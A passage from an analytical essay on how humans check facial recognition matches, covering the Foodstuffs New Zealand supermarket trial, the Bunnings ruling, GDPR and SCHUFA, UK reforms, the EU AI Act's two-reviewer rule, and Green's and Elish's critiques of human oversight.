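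The truth probably lies between these extremes. Some watchlist images were poor, which makes both kinds of mistake more likely. Some alerts may have gone unconfirmed because nobody checked them in time. To find out, the company would have needed someone else to recheck a sample of the rejected alerts before the store deleted the images, as the rules required it to do within 24 hours.

The company's general counsel, Julian Benefield, said that "with 1,742 positive alerts, we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". If he meant that over 98% of the alerts were correct, staff had at most about 35 false ones to catch, and they failed to confirm about 500 real offenders. If he meant that staff rarely approached the wrong person, the rate should be based on approaches, not alerts, because an alert that staff ignore can't lead to a wrongful approach. Consumer NZ made this point about the early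 results. There were nine mistakes in about 870 approaches, or roughly 1 in 100.

### How many mistakes there were

The count of mistakes grew as people looked more closely. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island announced one "well reported" misidentification and four cases in which staff had established a customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ pointed out that this made five misidentifications. Scarlatti counted nine in its final report.

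The Privacy Commissioner's inquiry raised the possible number further. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, quotes its breakdown of the store notes:

| What the store notes showed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or later found they had the wrong person | up to 13 |
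| Unclear whether the person matched or whether staff approached them | 70 |
| Staff approached the person, but the notes didn't record the match | 31 |
| Unclear about the status of the match and about any approach | 3 |

Sagen adds these up to 117 potential failures of the check, then calls all 117 failures, which the notes don't support. Most may only be careless record-keeping. Even the 13 may include people who were on the watchlist but whom staff approached before a second employee had confirmed the match. Still, the notes don't rule out a much higher error rate. If staff had approached the wrong person in all 117 cases, about 13% of the approaches would have been mistakes instead of 1%.

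Another set of figures suggests that staff sometimes acted without a confirmed match. NZ Herald reported that staff asked the person to leave after just under half of the alerts, only watched them after about a quarter, and did nothing after another quarter. That last quarter is about 435 alerts, but 534 were never confirmed, so staff may have watched or approached around 100 people on an unconfirmed match, although the fractions are too rough to be sure.

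Telling staff that two people must agree isn't enough, as the 31 approaches with no recorded match show. Software could enforce the rule by hiding the instruction to approach until two employees had each logged a decision. This would also produce the records that the inquiry lacked. Urgent warnings about a violent person might need an exception, so that staff could keep their distance while they checked.

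### The Rotorua shopper

In April 2024, staff at the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for a thief and removed her from the shop, even though she showed them identification. iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition* reports that she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that facial recognition technology is discriminatory.

Her identification should have helped more than Shaun Thompson's passport did in London, because staff had no power to detain her and no crime in progress to stop. But the watchlist recorded a name only if the person had volunteered one. If the entry had no name, like most of Rite Aid's entries, her card couldn't show that it was for someone else. She would have had to persuade the employees that the face in the picture wasn't hers after they had decided it was. If the entry had a name, ignoring her identification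 is much harder to excuse.

Scarlatti attributed all nine wrongful approaches to a failure in the human process. This is fair in that two careful people should have stopped them. But by Consumer NZ's account, staff in the first five cases approached the customer after an incorrect match, so both the software and the staff made a mistake. Warren Rajah's case at Sainsbury's was different, because Facewatch said its alert had been about another man.

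Foodstuffs' response to the mistakes also suggests that staff weren't the only problem. Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*, a law firm's account of the inquiry, says that Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentifications. A higher threshold helps only if the software has been reporting people who don't look enough like the watchlist image. According to Sagen, the inquiry also found that Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began, and that this failure was one of four factors in a serious misidentification. Foodstuffs says it has since trained staff further and changed how they verify matches.

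Webster's office described the threshold as the "likelihood of the images matching". Taken literally, this would mean that at least 90% of the 1,742 alerts, or 1,568, were correct. Staff confirmed 360 fewer. Either they failed to confirm hundreds of correct alerts or, more probably, the 90% figure was an ordinary similarity score.

It is also unclear what the change to 92.5% did. Webster's office says it changed the score that triggered an alert, but Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified* describes it as a threshold for staff intervention. If the software kept raising alerts at 90% and staff ignored those below 92.5%, staff rejected some of the 534 unconfirmed alerts because of their scores, without comparing the faces. Those rejections would not measure how well people check matches.

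Nobody knows whether Māori shoppers were more likely to be wrongly approached, because Foodstuffs, citing privacy, recorded no ethnicity data on the people it misidentified. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data ethicist, told Consumer NZ that he would be offended if a supermarket asked whether he was Māori, but that staff could have noted what they saw. Even perfect records of the nine known cases could have revealed only a very large difference.

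The concern is reasonable, since the software's developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. Simpson Grierson notes that they had trained it on similar groups in Australia, which reduces the risk. Webster relied on human checks to address the remaining risk, although, as with British database searches, these checks can't by themselves remove an imbalance between groups. His office also expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and the way stores respond, which would at least show whether an imbalance exists.

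A mistaken supermarket ban can leave some people with few other places to buy food. According to Simpson Grierson, 95% of New Zealanders shop with one of the country's two main grocery companies in any given week.

### The 16% fall in serious harm

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour in the trial stores by 16%. The category covers assaults, verbal abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct. The company first put the number of incidents avoided at 130, then at around 100, and at about 115 in its 2026 documents.

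The 16% reduction is relative to an estimate of how many incidents would have happened without the cameras. If 115 incidents were 16% of that estimate, Scarlatti must have expected about 720 incidents in the 25 stores and observed about 600.

The original plan was to use at least 25 similar stores without facial recognition to estimate how incidents in the trial stores would have changed without it. If incidents had risen by 10% in the comparison stores and fallen by 5% in the trial stores, for instance, the difference could be attributed to facial recognition. According to Sagen's summary of the inquiry report, the comparison stores lost interest and reported fewer and fewer incidents. This drop in reporting would have looked like a fall in crime, so comparing the trial stores with them would have made facial recognition look less useful than it was.

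Scarlatti instead compared how outcomes changed over time, without randomly assigning stores to the two groups. That avoids relying on bad data from the comparison stores, but it makes other explanations harder to exclude. Incidents might have fallen because managers in the trial stores paid more attention to security, or because the stores had joined after an unusually bad period. The staff who recorded incidents also knew their store had the cameras, which could bias the result in either direction. They might have wanted the trial to succeed, but they also had a new reason to report offenders: to put them on the watchlist.

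Consumer NZ thought the early figure of 130 implausible, because Foodstuffs had reported only 130 assaults and incidents of abuse across all 320 of its stores in the six months to March 2024. That is 0.4 per store, while Scarlatti's estimate implies about 29 per store in the trial, roughly 70 times as many. The trial stores may have been more dangerous than average, but surely not by that much. Scarlatti must have used a much broader definition, or staff in the trial stores must have recorded far more of the incidents that occurred. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer NZ the data that might have settled the question.

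The evidence is still better than what British shops have published. Sainsbury's relied on its own logs from two stores, while the Foodstuffs trial covered 25 stores and had an outside evaluator and a regulator who examined the results. Webster accepted that the system had reduced serious harm, although the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) advises "a degree of caution". Sagen objects that Foodstuffs paid Scarlatti and that Webster's office had proposed the trial, so neither was a complete outsider. That is a reason to publish the underlying data, but it doesn't show the estimate is wrong.

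Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributes about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away. That split implies the approaches prevented 50 to 58 of the 100 to 115 incidents avoided, or about one for every 15 to 17 people approached. The other half depended little on how well staff compared faces, since people who stay away never set off an alert.

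Barker concluded that the benefits outweighed the nine wrongful approaches. On the published numbers, the cameras prevented at least 11 serious incidents for each customer known to have been wrongly approached, and most people would probably accept that trade. The trade looks much worse if many of the 104 unclear cases were also mistakes. According to the inquiry report, which Sagen quotes, the evaluator judged that the technology most likely makes wrongful approaches more common because staff approach more people. Guards working from memory also sometimes stop the wrong person, but no one counted how often that happened in the comparison stores.

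Foodstuffs North Island kept the cameras after the trial. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives Scarlatti's later estimate of a 13% reduction in serious harm and 369 incidents avoided from the start of the trial to the beginning of July 2026. Subtracting the 115 avoided during the trial leaves 254 in almost 22 months, or about 12 a month compared with 16 during the trial. If the number of stores stayed the same, the effect has weakened a little. Offenders may have got used to the cameras, or the first estimate may have been slightly high.

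The current rules keep the two-person check and raise the threshold to 93%. They also add a review of each watchlist every three months to find poor images and entries that cause too many false alerts.

The system now deletes each alert's image at midnight. It sends Foodstuffs a record of the alert without the image, and the company keeps that record for three years. Foodstuffs can therefore count how often staff reject alerts, but if a customer complains the next day, nobody can compare the two faces again. Keeping the image longer when an alert led staff to approach a customer would affect few people and would mostly protect those who had been wrongly accused.

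### Bunnings and the question before the check

Australia's main dispute over facial recognition in shops was about whether a shop could scan its customers at all. Bunnings, a hardware chain, scanned everyone who entered 63 of its stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and 2021, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). The privacy regulator counts 62 stores. The software compared hundreds of thousands of customers with a database of people Bunnings considered high-risk.

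In November 2024, the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that Bunnings' scanning had breached the Privacy Act. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists her five main points. Customers had not consented, and they did not know about the scanning because signs were unclear or missing. Bunnings had not trained staff properly to use the technology, had no clear policy on handling the information, and had gone beyond the minimum reasonably needed to deal with organised theft and threats.

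The Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed her ruling on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). Australian law has an exception for a "permitted general situation", which can include action against unlawful activity. According to Bright Law's *Case note*, the tribunal found that the exception applied because facial recognition was a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders. Kind and the tribunal used the same legal test but disagreed about the facts. Law Society Journal's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* warns other shops against treating the result as a general endorsement.

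Bunnings lost on other points. The tribunal agreed with Kind that the company had failed to notify customers properly, lacked adequate practices and procedures, and had not carried out a formal, documented risk assessment, according to National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026).

The central argument was therefore about collecting faces, which happens before any employee sees an alert. Perfect reviewers would not have made the collection lawful in Kind's view, nor would they satisfy the French regulator's objection to gesture detection. Staff checks came into the case mainly through her criticism of the training. Neither her five points nor the breaches the tribunal upheld set a standard for how many employees must confirm a match or how carefully they must compare the faces.

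Webster gave the check more weight in New Zealand. He thought the cameras intruded heavily on customers' privacy because they scanned everyone, but he accepted this because of the safeguards, including the two-person rule and the quick deletion of images. A New Zealand shop that dropped the second reviewer could not simply rely on his finding. This makes it more important to know whether the second reviewer achieves anything, which can't be established from the trial's figures.

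Proper notice, on which Bunnings lost twice, is also difficult to provide. Foodstuffs publicised its trial and put up signs at the entrances and inside the stores, but only 67% of the customers in a survey that Sagen cites knew that their store used facial recognition. The other third would have had little reason to suspect a false alert if an employee had asked them to leave.

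## What the law requires of the person who checks

The Bunnings case was mainly about whether a shop may scan its customers' faces at all. European law also limits automated decisions about people, and whether those limits apply can depend on whether a person checks the results.

### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law allows them or the person has explicitly agreed. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use biometric data to identify someone. The person can normally give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

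A separate EU data protection directive covers the police. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and gives people at least a right to human intervention.

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. Suppose a shop connects its cameras to a gate that locks when the software recognises a banned customer. Article 22 probably covers the gate if the ban affects the customer seriously enough. But if an employee has to press a button to lock the gate, the shop can argue that a person took the decision, even if the employee presses it every time the software reports a match.

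European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in joint guidelines from 2018 by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that it is still unclear how much human involvement is enough, and that outsiders can almost never prove that a person really made a decision.

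A reviewer who sincerely checks a decision can take it outside the rule on solely automated decisions, even without adding any information. Thames Valley Police attributed Alvi Choudhury's arrest to the investigating officers' "own visual assessment". On that account, a person made the decision, so the arrest wasn't solely automated.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving blindly, because nearly every alert may be right, as in Western Australia. Sending reviewers false test alerts would show whether they are checking. A reviewer who caught 79% of these, as volunteers did with the hardest pairs in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, would accept five in a row only about four times in 10,000, while a reviewer who approves everything would always accept all five.

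### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor credit score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

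Warren Rajah faced a similar gap in London. Sainsbury's staff told him to contact Facewatch, and Facewatch said it had played no part in the staff approaching him. His case differs from SCHUFA because the alert was apparently about another man. But if shops nearly always ejected the people in Facewatch's alerts, the SCHUFA judgment would support treating the alert as the decision. Facewatch could reply that its analysts check matches and that managers can ignore the alerts. British courts also don't have to follow the judgment, which came after the UK left the EU.

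An alert can count as the decision at one step and not at the next. By the commissioner's account, all 292 alerts in the Western Australian trial led to an interaction with police. Under the SCHUFA test, there would be a strong case that the alert was the decision to approach someone, though a short conversation may not affect that person significantly enough for the rule to apply. An arrest clearly would be significant enough, but 170 of the alerts didn't lead to one, so officers must have relied on more than the alert when they decided whom to arrest.

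Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as covering cases where the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, which would make it much harder to avoid the rule by adding a reviewer. But the court did not specify how often a reviewer must depart from the score, and the case concerned lenders using SCHUFA's credit scores, not reviewers checking faces.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

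Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British versions of both rules. The police version, section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018 (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018), has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and as significant if it has an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect.

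The new wording makes it harder to argue that a token reviewer is enough, but the section doesn't define meaningful involvement. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. That definition fits software that flags suspicious gestures better than it fits face matching, which only suggests who someone is. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

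The Act also loosened the rules by letting organisations take many significant decisions automatically, as long as they inform the person and offer ways to respond, contest the decision and get human intervention. Police can skip these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. The law firm Wiggin notes in *Automated decision making* that strict limits remain on the use of especially sensitive data. This includes biometric data used to identify people, so the change does little to loosen the rules for face matching. It may do more for software that detects guns or gestures without identifying anyone.

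The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, explains the equivalent rules for organisations other than the police, including shops. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the ICO published it on 31 March 2026. Another firm, Freeths, reports in *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* that the consultation was due to close on 29 May. No final version is known yet.

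The ICO's draft guidance requires human involvement to be active rather than token, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. The draft also lists effects on health, finances and people's choices among the signs that a decision is significant. A year's ban from several local shops, including the only pharmacy nearby, might therefore be significant, while a single request to leave a shop may not be.

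The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that regulators shouldn't rely on how an operator describes its software. Many employers said their tools only supported human decisions, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator found there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Police forces and shops also claim that their software only makes suggestions, although neither finding is about cameras.

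### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

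Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They caution that suppliers may think a printed warning is enough to meet the duty, and argue that the law should demand measures that reduce the bias. Fysh and Bindemann's experiments support this argument, since wrong labels misled students even after a warning.

The law also places the explicit duty about automation bias on the supplier, but the employer controls many causes of that bias, such as workload, training and time pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as giving employers a similar duty. Even then, a breach would be hard to prove, because one wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased. Experts would need to examine many decisions, perhaps with time stamps showing how long the reviewer looked at each alert.

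Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may also disagree about what the right decision was, for example in hiring. This is less of a problem with face matching, because the person in the picture either is or isn't the one on the watchlist, and an operator can test reviewers on pairs of images for which it knows the answer.

The AI Act's most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, which includes matching passers-by or customers against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand had two reviewers but didn't require them to decide separately, so it might not meet this standard. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law, so police could need only one reviewer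 to stop a suspect even though a supermarket would need two to eject a customer.

The Act restricts live facial recognition by police more directly. Since February 2025, police in the EU may use it in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a serious crime listed in the Act. National law must permit it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

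The review duties were due to apply to remote biometric identification from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Bridges: a reviewer doesn't replace a bias test

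Britain's Court of Appeal considered in 2020 whether a human check is enough to prevent discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their actions affect equality. The lower court had found no breach of that duty, and was somewhat reassured that two people, at least one of them a police officer, looked at a match before anyone acted on it.

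The Court of Appeal disagreed. The duty governed the process the force had to follow, and the force had never properly checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying others. They didn't find that the software was biased. The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data for commercial reasons, but the court said this didn't relieve the force of its own duty.

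A reviewer also can't correct the kind of imbalance the Essex tests looked for, where software recognises one group more often than another. The High Court's 2026 ruling on London's policy did not revisit this part of the Bridges judgment, because the claimants hadn't relied on the equality duty.

### Britain's planned statute

No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition (POST). The government consulted on one between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 13,845 submissions (Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included the rules in a Police Reform Bill (Computer Weekly's *Civil society*).

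The government set out its proposals on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and a single oversight body. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that body could seek a court injunction against a force in extreme cases. Police would need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Police and private companies would each get a code of practice.

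The Home Office's announcement doesn't set a standard for the officer who compares the faces. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes a system "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one". The bias tests would in effect put part of the Bridges judgment into statute, but a force could pass the tests without knowing how well its officers reject wrong matches.

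By 17 November the bill had not reached Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses. Big Brother Watch objected that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". How much accountability they offer will depend on how the bill is drafted, since Parliament could attach penalties to breaking a code.

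The ICO wants data protection law to remain central under the new system, according to the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). If that law does, officers' checks will still have to amount to meaningful human involvement. A minister has promised that the bill will bring the rules for shops closer to those for police where appropriate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wants the private-sector code to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

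### One alert under each rule

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's software matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, and officers stopped him for what his supporters say was more than 20 minutes. The EU rules didn't apply in London and the British reform came later, but the table covers what would have happened if each had applied that day. It assumes that an officer compared the pictures before the stop, as the force says its officers do.

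| Rule | Would it have changed the outcome? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police directive, Article 11 | No | An officer decided to stop him |
| SCHUFA test | Probably not | The main safeguard is human intervention, and he was already talking to officers |
| Britain's 2025 reform | Probably not | Officers could question him and let him go, so their involvement was probably meaningful |
| AI Act: awareness and override | Probably not | Officers could already disregard the alert |
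| AI Act: two reviewers | Probably not | A second person would have seen the same family resemblance, and police may be exempt |
| AI Act: limits on live police use | Probably yes | Police would have needed approval to search for a particular suspect |
| Bridges | No | Tests for bias between groups don't stop software confusing brothers |
| Planned British statute | Unknown | There is no bill yet |

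The limits on live police use would have mattered because they apply before the cameras go on. Police could have asked for permission to look for Thompson's brother because they suspected him of inflicting grievous bodily harm, which is serious enough to be on the AI Act's list. But they would have needed a reason to expect him near London Bridge, and a general watchlist at a crime hotspot would not have been enough.

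Brothers are an unusually hard test for rules about comparing faces. With an ordinary lookalike, a second reviewer who decided separately could prevent some stops, but adding one would also mean missing more wanted people.

None of the review rules addresses what went wrong once officers were talking to Thompson. Requiring officers to end a stop when someone shows reliable identification, unless they have specific evidence against it, might have shortened the encounter. It would also help some wanted people who carry a relative's passport.

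### Green's argument and Elish's

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms.

1. People can't reliably correct an algorithm. They follow some of its mistakes and overrule some of its correct answers.
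2. The policies assume that people can, and allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that someone oversees them.
3. The oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error instead of on those who chose or built the system.

The evidence on cameras only partly supports the first step. In experiments by Carragher and colleagues, people overruled many correct answers from an accurate face matching system, and in other studies, wrong labels misled reviewers. But how well people do depends on the task. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitors filtered out nearly everything the company's gun detector flagged.

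British database searches illustrate the second and third steps. The promise of human review helped justify police chiefs' return to the lower match threshold, even though that threshold made the review harder.

On the fourth step, Green draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused on operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had also contributed.

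Omnilert's design made the cancellation easy to miss at Kenwood High School, so blaming only the principal would leave the next principal with the same problem.

Blaming the reviewer can also be fair. If Facewatch's account is right, staff at Sainsbury's compared Rajah with a picture of another man and still chose him. Whether that was mainly their fault depends on how clear the picture was, how much time they had and how they had been trained. Elish's idea is a reason to ask those questions, but it doesn't mean the operator is always innocent.

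Nor do companies always need someone to blame. ZeroEyes stood by its analyst after the clarinet alert in Florida.

### Replies to Green

A check can be worth having even if it often fails. In London, the on-screen check may have spared up to four of the ten people whom the software wrongly flagged in 2024–25, though nobody knows how many correct alerts officers rejected. This counters the claim that human review is useless, but London's figures don't resolve Green's complaint that governments rely on it without knowing what it achieves.

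Operators could also design the human check to reduce bias and test whether it does. Laux and Ruschemeier describe measures that courts have considered against other biases, such as slowing decisions, simplifying the task and recording decisions to reveal patterns. They also suggest that Europe's technical standards for the AI Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They think the best evidence might come from experiments on the actual reviewers, but doubt that lawmakers will require such expensive tests for every high-risk system.

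If regulators test reviewers but punish only wrong approvals, operators may train them to reject too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think the AI Act may already favor rejection, since it names automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust a machine that is right. A test that counts wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals would correct this.

This second reply supports Green more than it refutes him. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get democratic approval. He doesn't want governments to remove the reviewer and let the software decide. The delay could let wanted people go free while a force ran its tests. But a force could run a small trial with test alerts in weeks, and face matching suits this kind of test because the force would know the right answers.

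The strongest objection to abandoning human review is that people could end up worse off. Without an officer to talk to, people whom the software wrongly flagged in London could not have cleared up the mistake on the spot. Yet the law also gives operators a reason to add reviewers who do little. Under both the GDPR and the British reform, people lose the special rights that come with an automated decision, such as the right to contest it, once a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. A mistaken stop feels the same to them either way, though they may still have other remedies.

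Lawmakers could remove that incentive by giving people an explanation of any serious decision that began with an alert, and a way to contest it. The Rite Aid order comes close, because its conditions apply even if an employee approves every match. Detroit's settlement goes further on arrests by requiring evidence that doesn't come from the face match, so having a person approve the match isn't enough.
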